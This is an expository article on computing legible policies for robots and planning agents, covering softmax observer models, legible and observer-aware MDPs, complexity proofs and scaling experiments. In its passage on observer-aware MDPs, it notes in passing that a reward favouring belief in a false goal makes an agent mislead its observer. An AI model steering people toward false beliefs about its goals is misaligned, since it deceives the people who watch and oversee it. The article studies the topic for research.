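# Why legible policies are hard to compute for many goals and for learned agents

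## What is a legible policy, and how small are the problems it has been computed for?

A policy is the rule that determines which action an agent, such as a robot arm, a car or a program moving through a simulated maze, takes in each situation. In robotics and automated planning, a legible policy is one chosen so that an observer can infer the agent's goal early from its actions. The term comes from handwriting, which people do more carefully for other readers than in their diaries.

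The standard example is a robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. If the hand moves straight to the object on the right, a person watching cannot tell for much of the way which one it will grasp. Swinging out to the right at the start makes the path longer but lets the person know almost at once.

Legible behaviour is useful where an agent and its partner cannot stop to talk. In the opening example of *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a leader and a follower must meet at one of several exits in a grid. Only the leader knows which exit, so the follower has to infer it from the leader's route. Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, describe two cars approaching a junction from opposite directions. One driver wants to turn across the other's path, and the other driver can accelerate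 early to show that they do not intend to yield. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, contrast legibility, where an agent makes its purpose clear while it acts, with most work on explaining AI systems, where the system justifies a decision after taking it.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined legibility mathematically for moving robots. Later work extended the idea to tasks made of many separate decisions, including tasks in which actions can fail. Researchers have computed legible policies only for small problems, and the definitions partly explain why.

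### From actions to beliefs

Legible planning needs a model of how a person infers a goal from an action. Psychologists have found that people treat movement as goal-directed and expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently, which they call the principle of rational action. An observer who reasons this way judges how sensible an action would be for each goal the agent might have. Planners use a Markov decision process to quantify how sensible each action is.

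A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The Q-function of an MDP gives the expected total reward of taking an action in a state and acting optimally afterwards:

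Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), where V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

The value of a state, V(s), is the highest total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. An ordinary planner computes Q, which scores each action in each state, and takes the highest-scoring action.

A legible planner has more to compute, because it must also consider goals the agent does not have. The candidate goals are those the planner assumes the observer considers possible, and the true goal is the one the agent is pursuing. Each candidate goal g has its own reward function, and therefore its own MDP and Q-function, Q_g. Dynamic programming computes one Q-function in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, but the planner must repeat this for every candidate goal.

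The next ingredient is the observer model, the planner's assumption about how the observer turns actions into beliefs about goals. The usual choice is the softmax observer, who expects an agent with goal g to take each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its Q-value:

π(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q_g(s, a′))

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the observer expects the agent to prefer better actions. At β = 0 the observer expects random behaviour, and as β approaches infinity the observer expects only optimal actions. At values in between, the observer expects the agent to act sensibly overall but sometimes wastefully.

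The observer's belief b is a probability distribution over the candidate goals. When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(g) = T_g(s, a, s′) π(a | s, g) b(g) / Σ_h T_h(s, a, s′) π(a | s, h) b(h)

The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate goal h. In most goal-reaching tasks, the goal doesn't affect how the world responds to an action, so the transition terms cancel and only the softmax probabilities matter. If the observer sees where the agent ends up but not which action it attempted, the formula must also sum over all the actions that could have led there. Miura and Zilberstein (2021) set out both versions in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*. They justify the softmax form by citing a 2009 study in which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum found that people's ratings of an agent's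 possible goals correlated well with beliefs computed this way.

### Scoring a whole course of action

Belief at one moment does not yet say how legible a whole movement is, since an observer always knows the goal by the end. Dragan and colleagues therefore reward confidence that comes early. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, a paper that merges the 2013 definition with a method for generating the motion, write the score as a weighted average over the duration of the movement:

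legibility(path) = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger near the start; for example, it can be the time remaining. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it approaches 1 only if the observer is confident of the right goal almost from the first moment.

Their observer judges whole paths instead of single actions. It treats a path as exponentially less probable the more it costs. The probability of seeing the path so far, given a goal, is then the share of all routes to that goal which begin in this way. Computing that share exactly would mean summing over every possible continuation, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sum by the cheapest continuation alone. With C for the cost of the path so far, x for the current position and D_g for the least cost of reaching goal g, the result is

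P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(−C − D_g(x)) / exp(−D_g(start))

For each goal g, the observer compares the total cost of reaching g by way of the observed path with the cost of going there directly. A goal loses probability if the observed path is a detour on the way to it.

Miura and Zilberstein built the same preference into the reward of an MDP. In their legible MDP, the agent's reward at each step is minus the distance between the observer's current belief and full certainty about the true goal. In 2018, a group led by Aleck MacNally measured legibility in deterministic tasks by the total cost of the agent's actions before the observer's belief in the true goal passes a threshold. Faria and colleagues score each state and action by itself, without tracking the observer's belief over time.

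Legibility is easy to confuse with predictability and explicability. A predictable agent moves the way an observer who already knows its goal would expect. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) defines an explicable agent as one whose behaviour fits at least one of the explanations the observer already has in mind, even if she cannot tell which.

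Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people distinguish legible movements from predictable ones. They showed 432 online participants videos of a simulated point, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. Some participants rated how well the movement matched what they had expected, while others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewards early correct answers, the average was 6.75 for the exaggerated movement and 5.73 for the direct one, compared with 2.5 expected from random guessing. The effect was statistically significant but small. The direct movement matched expectations better overall, though not for the robot, where people's expectations varied widely.

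### A grid with two goals

In a small example, an agent starts at (0,0) on an open grid and can move one cell up, down, left or right. Each step costs 1. The candidate goals are A at (−3,4) and B at (3,4), both seven steps away, and the true goal is B. The observer has β = 1 and initially considers both goals equally likely. There is no discounting.

If the agent steps right, it is six steps from B and eight from A. Counting the step just taken, the whole trip takes 7 steps if the goal is B and 9 if it is A, so the Q-values of that step are −7 and −9. By symmetry, the denominators of the softmax formula are equal for the two goals at the start position, so they cancel. The odds on B against A are exp(−7)/exp(−9) = e², about 7.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.88 for B. A second step right multiplies the odds by e² again. A step up brings the agent closer to both goals by the same amount,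 so it leaves the odds unchanged.

| Moves so far | Steps left to B | Steps left to A | Belief in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 0.50 |
| One up | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| One right | 6 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Two right | 5 | 9 | 0.98 |

The path-based observer of Dragan and Srinivasa gives the same figures. All these moves lie on shortest paths to B, so the agent can be legible here without taking a longer path. An ordinary planner ranks all 35 shortest paths equally, since each is 7 steps long, but their legibility scores differ. If each moment is weighted by the number of steps remaining, going right three times and then up four times scores about 0.96, while going up first and then right scores about 0.56.

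The figures depend heavily on β. After the same step right, an observer with β = 0.5, who expects a more careless agent, reaches only 0.73, while one with β = 2 reaches 0.98.

### What legibility can cost

In the grid, the informative moves happen to be efficient too, but often they are not. In one of the mazes that Miura and Zilberstein use, with nine possible moves and two goals, the legible agent begins with a detour to the south. An observer with β = 1 gives a southward step a probability of about 0.08 if the goal is A and 0.05 if it is B. If the observer starts with equal beliefs, that step raises its probability for A from 0.5 to roughly 0.6, but it makes the agent's path longer.

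Their blocks world shows the same thing in a task without geometry. A robot stacks four lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS, and its true goal is ARMS. Picking up a block always works, but putting one down fails one time in ten and drops the block on the table. The optimal plan starts by unstacking the S, but so does an optimal plan for RAMS, so the observer can't tell from that move which word is the goal. The maximally legible policy first puts the R on top of the A, which makes RAMS harder to reach and so suggests that the goal is ARMS.

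Miura and Zilberstein note that a maximally legible policy can be arbitrarily worse than an optimal one in the task's own reward. This can happen in the grid if the agent's objective drops the step cost and rewards only the observer's belief in B. Suppose the agent walks right to (3,0), directly below B. From there, steps up, right and down all multiply the odds on B by the same factor, about 1.6. An agent that paces between (3,0) and (3,1) therefore raises the observer's belief in B exactly as fast as one that walks up to B, but it never arrives, and its step costs in the task's own reward grow without limit.

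Miura and Zilberstein partly fix this by adding a closing action that ends the task and is available only at the goal. They show that, under mild conditions, the observer's belief reaches full certainty only once the agent has taken this action. In the grid, this makes walking to B better than pacing, but it does not make the agent careful about cost on the way. They note that in the junction example, a car that maximises legibility alone may not stop even when the car ahead of it slows down.

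Dragan and Srinivasa found a version of the problem in robot motion and proved it for a simple case. With two goals and a cost function that favours short, smooth paths, bending the path further away from the wrong goal always improves the legibility score a little. An optimiser that follows the score therefore keeps bending the path, and the path's cost rises without bound.

Both pairs of researchers add a constraint. Dragan and Srinivasa maximise legibility while capping the total cost of the path, and they call the region under the cap a trust region. They do this partly because of how observers respond. In the user studies in *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), measured legibility rose inside the region, but movement outside it confused people and made them less confident about the robot's intent.

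Miura and Zilberstein cap the loss at each step instead. The agent may take an action a in state s only if V(s) − Q(s, a) ≤ δ, where V and Q are the value functions for the true goal. They prefer this to a cap on the expected total loss because the standard method for a total cap needs a variable for every reachable combination of state and belief, and there can be very many of these. But small losses add up, so n steps can lose as much as n times δ. In the grid, each wasted step loses exactly 2, so any δ below 2 leaves only the shortest paths. This rules out the pacing but permits the legible route.

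The agent's own reward is also a narrow measure when a person shares the task. In *Legible Action Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhu, Gabler and Wollherr had ten participants take turns with a robot to assemble LEGO shapes, without telling them which of three shapes was the target. Each participant completed 18 runs. In some runs, the robot always placed the nearest useful piece. In others, it chose placements that revealed the target until the person had probably identified it, then returned to efficient placements. Participants rated the robot as more efficient and more helpful in these legible runs. Questionnaire answers from ten people are modest evidence, but they suggest that a drop in the robot's own reward isn't necessarily a loss to the team.

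### The problems solved so far

The next table gives the sizes of the problems in these studies and adds a study of learned policies. In *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, Persiani and Hellström adjust an agent's choices after training so that they stand out from those of its other policies. They first use a small grid, then a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q-values) that steers through tunnels scattered with coloured cells. Miura and Zilberstein's short paper gives no state count for the blocks world, but four blocks can stand in 73 arrangements, and there are 52 more with one block in the robot's hand, for a total of 125 states.

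| Domain | Number of states | Candidate goals | Source of the observer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for an object (Dragan and Srinivasa) | Continuous paths | 2 in the test with people | Assumed: cheaper paths exponentially more likely |
| Blocks world, two words (Miura and Zilberstein) | 125 | 2 | Assumed: softmax, β = 1 |
| LEGO assembly (Zhu and colleagues) | Grouped by parts already built | 3 | Assumed: person expects the most efficient next action |
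| Mazes of fixed size (Faria and colleagues) | 625 | 3 to 10 | Assumed: compares exp(βQ) across goals |
| Mazes of growing size (Faria and colleagues) | 40 to 5,625 | 6 (3 in the smallest) | Assumed: compares exp(βQ) across goals |
| Open grid, learned Q-values (Persiani and Hellström) | 49 | 3 | Copied from the agent's own Q-values |
| Coloured tunnels, deep Q-network (Persiani and Hellström) | Network sees up to 20 cells ahead in a tunnel 12 cells wide | One policy per colour | Copied from the agent's own network |

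The largest maze, 75 cells by 75, has 5,625 states, fewer than the 8,192 that thirteen yes-or-no facts about the world can produce. The longest list has ten goals, and whoever specified the task also wrote the list. The tunnels come closest to the inputs that modern learned agents handle. Even there, Persiani and Hellström trained the network on one colour at a time and then derived one policy per colour from it, so the full set of things the agent might be doing was fixed before the observer saw it move.

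In the studies that involved people, participants mostly judged behaviour that the planner had already produced for an imagined observer. The researchers specified the observer model in advance or, in Persiani and Hellström's case, reused the agent's own Q-values. Persiani and Hellström assumed for simplicity that the observer shares these values, and they acknowledge that this may not hold in general. *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (2021) offers what its abstract calls initial evidence that, when actions have uncertain outcomes, people interpret legible behaviour better. A survey from April 2026, *The Legibility Methods in Agent Systems*, still lists scaling to changing targets and coping with partly hidden surroundings as unsolved.

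All the studies in the table depend on a list of possible goals, an assumed model of the observer, and an explicit goal for the agent, which is one of the goals on that list. The belief update sums over every goal on the list, using probabilities from the observer model. The planner steers the observer's belief towards the agent's goal.

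## What does it cost to plan against an observer's changing beliefs?

To steer an observer's belief, a planner has to keep track of that belief. An ordinary planner can choose the best action from the state of the world alone, because the route an agent took to reach a state doesn't affect what it should do next. A legible planner also has to consider the route, because the observer watched it and drew conclusions from it.

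A grid with three goals shows the difference. An agent stands at (0,0) on an open grid where each step costs 1, and the observer has β = 1. The candidate goals are A at (−3,3), B at (3,3) and C at (3,−3), all six steps away, and the true goal is B. A step right takes the agent closer to B and C but further from A, while a step up takes it closer to A and B but further from C.

| Observer's current belief in A, B and C | Belief in B after a step right | Belief in B after a step up |
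|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

The agent's position and goal are the same in both rows, but the more informative step differs. If the observer has nearly ruled out C, the agent should separate B from A, and if the observer has nearly ruled out A, it should separate B from C. Miura and Zilberstein make the general point in their 2020 paper that an optimal legible policy depends on the observer's current belief. The planner therefore needs an action for each pair of world state and belief, not just one for each world state.

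### Putting the belief into the state

In the legible MDP of Miura and Zilberstein, each state is a pair ⟨s, b⟩, where s is the state of the world and b is the observer's belief. The actions are those of the original problem. When the agent takes action a, the world moves to s′ with the usual probability under the true goal, and Bayes' rule updates the belief to b′. The belief adds no randomness, because a and s′ together determine b′. The legible MDP also has a discount factor separate from the task's, so a designer can decide how much more early confidence counts than late confidence.

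A planner builds and solves it in four steps:

1. Solve one ordinary MDP for each candidate goal and derive the softmax probabilities from it, as before.
2. Start from the initial world state and the observer's prior belief.
3. For each action and outcome, compute the next belief and reward its closeness to certainty about the true goal.
4. Find the policy over pairs ⟨s, b⟩ with the highest expected total reward.

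With ten goals in a maze of 625 cells, the first step requires solving ten ordinary MDPs of 625 states each, which a laptop can do quickly. Nearly all the difficulty is in the last step, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs.

The observer-aware MDP (OAMDP), which Miura and Zilberstein introduced a year later, generalizes this structure. It replaces goals with types, which can be any hidden characteristic of the agent, such as its intentions or capabilities. The belief function can be any rule that maps a history of states and actions to a belief, and the reward can depend in any way on the state, the action and the belief.

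Different rewards produce different behaviour. An agent can mislead its observer if the reward favours belief in a false goal. To make an agent explicable, the designer adds a possible agent type that acts at random and penalises the observer's belief in that type. In one maze, combining this penalty with the legibility reward shortened the agent's detour, since a long detour also makes the agent look random. In a blocks world where the observer doubts whether the robot can handle an oddly shaped block, the robot first picks that block up and puts it down again.

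Under such a general definition, a belief function might need a separate entry for every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Miura and Zilberstein therefore concentrate on observers who update by Bayes' rule from a fixed table of probabilities. The current belief then summarises everything in the history that matters to the observer.

They also show what the OAMDP leaves out by deriving it from the interactive POMDP, a much more general model in which each agent holds beliefs about the other agents' models of the world. They assume, among other things, that the observer takes no actions that matter, that the agent knows exactly how the observer reasons, and that both see the full state. The agent can then compute the observer's belief exactly. The first assumption is questionable even in their own example of a car approaching a pedestrian at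 a crosswalk, because pedestrians do react to cars. They defend it as reasonable for planning, since the car has to adapt to the pedestrian more than the pedestrian has to adapt to the car.

### Counting beliefs

A planner can make the set of beliefs finite by rounding them to a regular grid. At resolution 10, for example, every probability is a multiple of 0.1. With n goals and resolution m, the grid contains "m + n − 1 choose m" beliefs, and the total number of planning states is that number times the number of world states.

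| Candidate goals | Belief points at resolution 10 | Pairs in a maze of 625 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66 | 41,250 |
| 10 | 92,378 | about 57.7 million |
| 20 | 20,030,010 | about 12.5 billion |

These figures understate the computation needed when there are many goals. With 20 goals and no initial preference among them, the observer gives each a probability of 0.05, and this belief is not on the grid. The nearest points give ten of the goals 0.1 each and the other ten nothing. A planner can estimate the value of the true belief by averaging over surrounding points, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how close those points are. Doubling the resolution to 20 puts the uniform belief on the grid but raises the number of points for 20 goals to about 69 billion.

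Most of these points may never matter, because an agent that starts in a known state, with an observer whose prior is known, can produce only the beliefs that some sequence of moves leads to. Many sequences also lead to the same belief.

In the two-goal grid used earlier, with A at (−3,4) and B at (3,4), the observer's belief depends only on the agent's current cell, as long as the agent stays off the rows and columns that contain a goal. This makes the possible beliefs easy to count. Each softmax probability depends on how much closer the step brings the agent to the goal, and over several steps these changes add up to the starting distance minus the current distance, whatever the order of the moves. Going right and then up therefore produces the same belief as going up and then right. The belief would also depend only on the current cell with 20 goals on the open grid, although the full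 belief grid would then have 20 million points.

The pattern breaks down when the agent is in line with a goal, because fewer moves are efficient there and the softmax denominators differ between goals. In the column below B, each step up multiplies the odds on B by about 1.6, so the belief depends on where the agent entered the column. An agent that keeps to shortest paths can visit 20 cells and produce 30 different pairs of cell and belief, whereas a belief grid of resolution 10 over the same cells would have 220 pairs. Some of the 30 pairs are nearly identical, since the five beliefs possible on arrival at B all lie between 0.997 and 1.

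This saving disappears if the agent is allowed to waste steps. An agent that paces up and down in B's column creates a new belief with every step, so without a time limit it can reach infinitely many pairs. Capping the loss at each step, as described earlier, therefore also reduces the planner's work. Faria and colleagues avoid this growth by planning over world states alone, without tracking beliefs.

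### What the complexity theorems establish

Miura and Zilberstein ask how hard the problem is in the worst case when the observer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. They pose the problem as deciding whether, for a given OAMDP, number of steps and threshold, some policy has an expected total reward of at least that threshold.

They prove that this question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and PSPACE-complete if it also belongs to the class. Most computer scientists expect such problems to need exponential time in the worst case. An ordinary MDP can be solved in polynomial time.

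Membership in the class is easier to prove than hardness. The possible courses of events under a policy form a tree, and a computer can work through it one branch at a time, storing only the current branch. This holds if the number of steps is polynomial in the size of the input and the reward takes little memory to compute. The resulting complexity is lower than that of interactive POMDPs, which researchers consider doubly exponential.

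To prove hardness, Miura and Zilberstein translate a known PSPACE-complete puzzle into an OAMDP. The puzzle is a logical formula whose variables are set to true or false in a fixed order. A player chooses the values of some variables and must make the formula true whatever values the others take. In the translation, the agent sets the player's variables and chance sets the others. The world state records only the most recent variable, so the observer's belief stores the earlier ones.

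There is one type for each variable. When a variable becomes false, the observer's table gives that outcome probability zero under the matching type, so the belief in that type drops to zero and stays there under Bayes' rule. Once every variable has a value, the zeros in the belief mark the false variables and so determine the whole assignment. The reward is 1 if the formula is true under that assignment and 0 otherwise, so a policy with an expected reward of 1 exists exactly when the player can win.

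This proof works only if the number of types can grow, because a formula with n variables uses n + 2 types. For 20 variables, the pattern of zeros in a belief over the 22 types can record more than a million assignments. A belief over three goals can record far fewer this way. The proof therefore gives no evidence that planning is hard when there are few goals, and with three goals the number of points in a belief grid grows only with the square of its resolution.

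The OAMDP in the proof also differs from a typical legible planning problem in its observer and its reward. Its observer gives some events zero probability, whereas a softmax observer gives every action a nonzero probability. Its reward checks a logical formula, whereas a legibility reward measures how far the observer's belief is from certainty about one goal. The theorem covers OAMDPs in general, and this proof does not show how hard the legible special case is.

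Miura and Zilberstein's second theorem covers simpler policies, which fix one action for each world state and ignore the history. Even in a world without chance, finding the best such policy is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The reward still depends on the observer's belief, so the planner must still work out the beliefs that each policy would cause. This proof, too, uses the belief to record many separate choices.

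### Why existing belief planners do not transfer

Researchers have long studied planning with beliefs in partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), where the agent cannot see the full state of the world and acts on its own belief about it. Approximate solvers can handle POMDPs with hundreds of hidden states, so it is natural to try them on legible planning.

These solvers rely on the value function being convex in the belief. The reward in a POMDP is the average of the rewards in each possible state, weighted by the belief, so the best achievable value is the upper surface of a set of planes, called α-vectors. A plane computed at one belief gives a lower bound on the value at every other belief, so a solver can plan with a few hundred well-chosen beliefs instead of all of them.

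Legible planning loses this convex shape. In the two-goal grid, stepping right from the start multiplies the observer's odds on B by about 7.4. This raises a prior probability of 0.1 for B to 0.45 and a prior of 0.9 to 0.99. The two results average 0.72. A prior of 0.5, halfway between the two priors, rises to 0.88. A convex function's value at a midpoint is never above the average of its values at the two ends, so the value here is not convex.

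An OAMDP's value function may not be convex in the observer's belief, because the agent knows its own goal. In a POMDP, the belief also determines how probable each observation is, and this probability cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule. In an OAMDP, the agent's next state does not depend on the observer's belief, so the denominator remains. With three or more goals, the usual legibility reward is also non-convex, because it is the negative of a Euclidean distance. *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions* (Fehr, Buffet and colleagues) describes how the convex method extends to POMDPs whose reward depends on the belief, but that extension requires a convex reward.

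The value function can also jump between nearly identical beliefs. Suppose an observer gives goal A a probability of 0.9999, B 0.00009 and C 0.00001, and then sees something that an agent pursuing A could never cause. If the event was equally likely under B and C, the probability of B rises to 0.9. If the starting probabilities of B and C had been swapped, it would have risen only to 0.1. The two starting beliefs differ by less than 0.0001 in every entry, but they have very different values for an agent whose goal is B. A planner that estimates a belief's value from nearby beliefs can therefore be badly wrong in such cases.

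Miura and Zilberstein also considered translating an OAMDP into a POMDP whose hidden state includes the type. The natural translation fails because its observation probabilities do not add up to one. The complexity results imply that some efficient translation exists, but it would pass through the logical puzzle, and Miura and Zilberstein do not expect solving the resulting POMDP to be useful.

### Searching from the start, and rounding with a guarantee

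Without convexity, planners can still search forward from the starting state. Miura and Zilberstein tried two general methods, AO* and UCT. AO* builds a plan by repeatedly expanding its most promising part, and it finds an optimal policy if it runs to completion. UCT simulates many runs, choosing actions more often if they have done well so far. It approaches the optimum as the number of simulations grows, but a policy from a fixed number of simulations is not guaranteed to be optimal.

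With limits of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory, AO* failed on the legibility maze, which has two goals, and on one version of the crosswalk. The crosswalk has 31 positions for the car, 5 speeds and 11 positions for the pedestrian, or 1,705 world states. It has only two types of car, one that has noticed the pedestrian and one that has not. Rounding the beliefs to resolution 10 would give 18,755 pairs of world state and belief, which is a small problem. An exact search is harder because it does not round the beliefs. In the maze, the agent can reach up to nine cells at each step, so ten steps allow up to 3.5 billion routes.

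UCT did better. Miura and Zilberstein ran up to 100,000 simulations per problem, guided by the ordinary optimal policy. UCT improved on that policy in every problem except one, an explicability maze where the ordinary policy was already optimal. Planning further ahead generally made the problems harder, but in two cases it did not, because the agent had changed the observer's belief enough within the first few steps.

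*Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents two algorithms that round the observer's belief to a point on a regular grid. Grid-VI applies value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Grid-RTDP uses heuristic estimates to concentrate its updates on promising states. Concentrating updates this way suits legible planning because few of the grid's points may be reachable.

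Miura and colleagues prove theoretical guarantees for their algorithms. They also report that Grid-RTDP has good anytime performance, meaning it gives a good policy even if stopped early. Its anytime performance is comparable to that of the existing approach, which has no guarantees. The main gain is therefore the guarantees rather than speed, and a full sweep of the grid still has to process every point in the table above.

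Speech gives the agent another way to change an observer's beliefs, but it enlarges the search further because the planner must also decide what to say and when. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) shows that planning with both actions and explicit messages is intractable in the worst case. Its method reduces the computation by choosing physical actions separately from messages.

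### An observer who sees only part of the route

The planners above assume that the observer sees the full state of the world at every step. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the OAMDP to observers who see only part of it, such as a person watching a robot through a doorway. The agent still knows the full state and what the observer has seen, so it can reconstruct the observer's belief exactly.

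That belief now covers more. The observer is unsure of the agent's goal and also of where the agent is, so she needs a probability for every combination of the two. After each step she first moves her belief forward, using the softmax policy she expects, and then reweights it by the new observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ Σ_a O(a, s′, o) Σ_s T(s, a, s′) π(a | s) b(s)

Here each state s includes both position and goal, and O(a, s′, o) is the probability of observation o when action a leads to s′. The observer's belief in a goal is the sum of the probabilities she assigns to all states with that goal. Not seeing the agent is also evidence, because it means the agent is probably not in a cell she can see. Since the goal is part of the state, it can change along the way, which the original OAMDP does not allow.

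Lepers and colleagues prove that the problem remains PSPACE-complete for a Bayesian observer, so partial observability does not move it into a harder complexity class. It still makes planning harder in practice. In a maze with 30 cells and three goals, the observer's belief has 90 entries, and a regular grid of resolution 10 over these beliefs would have about 16 trillion points.

Lepers and colleagues therefore avoid a grid and adapt heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a POMDP method. HSVI keeps an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable value. It simulates runs from the start, takes the action that looks best under the upper bound, and moves to the outcome where the gap between the bounds matters most. It tightens both bounds at each point it visits. In a POMDP, convexity lets each update improve the bounds at other beliefs too. Here the value may jump between nearby beliefs,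 so they store bounds only for the exact pairs of state and belief that the search has visited.

The search depends heavily on its initial bounds. The simplest bounds assume the worst or best possible reward at every step forever. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, that is a hundred times the reward of a single step. A tighter lower bound takes a known policy that reaches the goal and applies the worst belief penalty only for as long as the policy is expected to take. The upper bound uses the best ordinary value and treats the observer as certain throughout. On the harder problems, these bounds gave better results at most of the stopping times, but not all.

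Their legibility test is a small maze with three possible goals, where the observer sees only one row of cells. Each move costs 0.01, and the softmax setting is roughly equivalent to β = 1 with a step cost of 1. HSVI stopped when the gap between its bounds on the starting value fell below 0.001, or after one hour. The reward is the sum of the movement cost and the legibility penalty, and the next table gives this total for three policies.

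| True goal | Observer-aware policy | Shortest-path policy | Softmax policy the observer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −3.59 | −4.12 | −6.76 |
| Middle | −3.10 | −3.56 | −7.59 |

The observer-aware agent improves the total by about 13% for each goal compared with the shortest-path policy. Lepers and colleagues stress the larger gap to the softmax policy, but this is a less fair comparison because the softmax policy makes random mistakes. The improvement requires extra movement. Judging by the move costs they report, the agent takes about 20 moves to reach the middle goal instead of 12.

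The agent makes many of its extra moves so that the observer will see it. When the goal is on the left, the agent heads for the leftmost visible cell instead of the one straight ahead, and returns to it several times before going on, because each sighting there raises the observer's belief in the left goal. The agent is penalized for every step on which the observer is unsure, so it benefits from convincing her before a long walk out of sight. When the remaining path is short, it does not go back. When the observer notices the agent in a visible cell only half the time, the agent takes a longer route with more visible cells instead of waiting to be seen.

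The pacing is rational only if the observer behaves like the one in the model, who attributes occasional backward steps to carelessness and still counts each sighting as evidence. A person might conclude that the robot was lost. Lepers and colleagues tested no human observers, and Dragan and Srinivasa found that robots caused confusion when they moved too far from efficient paths, which gives some reason to doubt that pacing would work on people.

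The movement cost also guards against an agent that never finishes, like the one that paced below its goal in the earlier grid. Lepers and colleagues found that once the observer is nearly certain, the legibility penalty becomes so small that HSVI has trouble settling on a policy that reaches the goal. They prove that if every step costs at least some fixed positive amount and rewards are not discounted, an agent that might never finish has an infinitely bad value. A small weight on the movement cost is enough for this.

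The search took much longer on the legibility and explicability problems than on those in which the agent only had to make its next action or position predictable. Lepers and colleagues think the mazes' shape is partly responsible. They ran the first two problems in open space, which has many more routes to consider, and the others in a maze made mostly of corridors.

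## How much is gained by scoring actions without tracking beliefs?

Legible planning takes a lot of computation when the planner tracks the observer's beliefs. Faria and colleagues reduce the computation by leaving beliefs out of the planning state. Their policy legible MDP (PoLMDP) gives every action in every state a fixed legibility score, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest total score.

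*Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions* (Faria, 2023), a doctoral thesis that covers the same method and tests, illustrates the idea with a small maze. One of the shortest routes to goal B passes through goal A, so an observer who sees the robot set off that way could easily expect it to stop at A. Another route to B is just as short but turns away from A early. An ordinary planner rates the two routes equally, while the legibility score favours the second.

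### One score for each state and action

The score for taking action a in state s, when the true goal is n, is

r_leg(s, a) = exp(β Q_n(s, a)) / Σ_m exp(β Q_m(s, a))

The sum runs over all the candidate goals m. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when the action is worth much more to an agent pursuing n than to an agent pursuing any other goal. A planner uses it in three steps:

1. Solve one ordinary MDP for each candidate goal and store its Q-function.
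2. Compute the score of every action in every state.
3. Solve one more ordinary MDP, which has the same states, actions and transitions but uses the score as its reward.

Scoring actions without tracking beliefs gives an ordinary MDP, because the score depends only on the current state and action. Value iteration solves it in polynomial time, and the resulting policy covers every starting state. Value iteration over world states alone cannot solve the legible MDP of Miura and Zilberstein, because its reward depends on the observer's belief.

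In a maze with 625 cells, five actions and ten goals, the first step produces 31,250 Q-values and the second produces 3,125 scores. A belief grid of resolution 10 for the same maze has about 57.7 million pairs of cell and belief. Each goal still needs its own Q-function. Ten goals require eleven MDPs for one true goal, or twenty if the agent must be ready to pursue any of the ten. But the number of MDPs grows in proportion to the number of goals, while the belief grid grows far faster.

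The method also needs the Q-functions before it can score actions. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes PoLMDP as simple to compute and implement, but points out that optimal policies are hard to obtain in advance when several agents are learning at once. Both Faria and *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) extend the score to teams of agents.

Faria and colleagues present PoLMDP as a close relative of the legible MDP. Suppose the legible MDP measured the distance between the observer's belief b and certainty by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Certainty gives the true goal probability 1 and all others 0, so the distance is 1 − b(true goal), and reducing it is the same as raising the observer's belief in the true goal. PoLMDP uses its score as a substitute for that belief, but computes the score afresh at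 each step from one state and one action.

### The scaling test

Faria and colleagues compared PoLMDP with the legible MDP in simulated mazes. The robot could move in four directions or stay put, and each move failed 15% of the time, leaving it in the same cell. One set of tests used a 25-by-25-cell maze with 3 to 10 goals. The other used mazes of 40, 100, 625, 1,600, 2,500, 3,600 and 5,625 cells, with six goals in each except the smallest, which had room for only three.

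For each setting, they sampled 250 pairs of starting position and goal and gave each method up to two hours per pair. Runs that found no solution in that time counted as failures.

| Mazes | Goals | Legible MDP failures | PoLMDP failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 100 cells | 3 and 6 | 4% to 13% | 0% |
| 625 cells | 3 to 10 | Mostly 40% to 60% | 0% |
| 1,600 to 5,625 cells | 6 | Mostly 40% to 60% | 0% |

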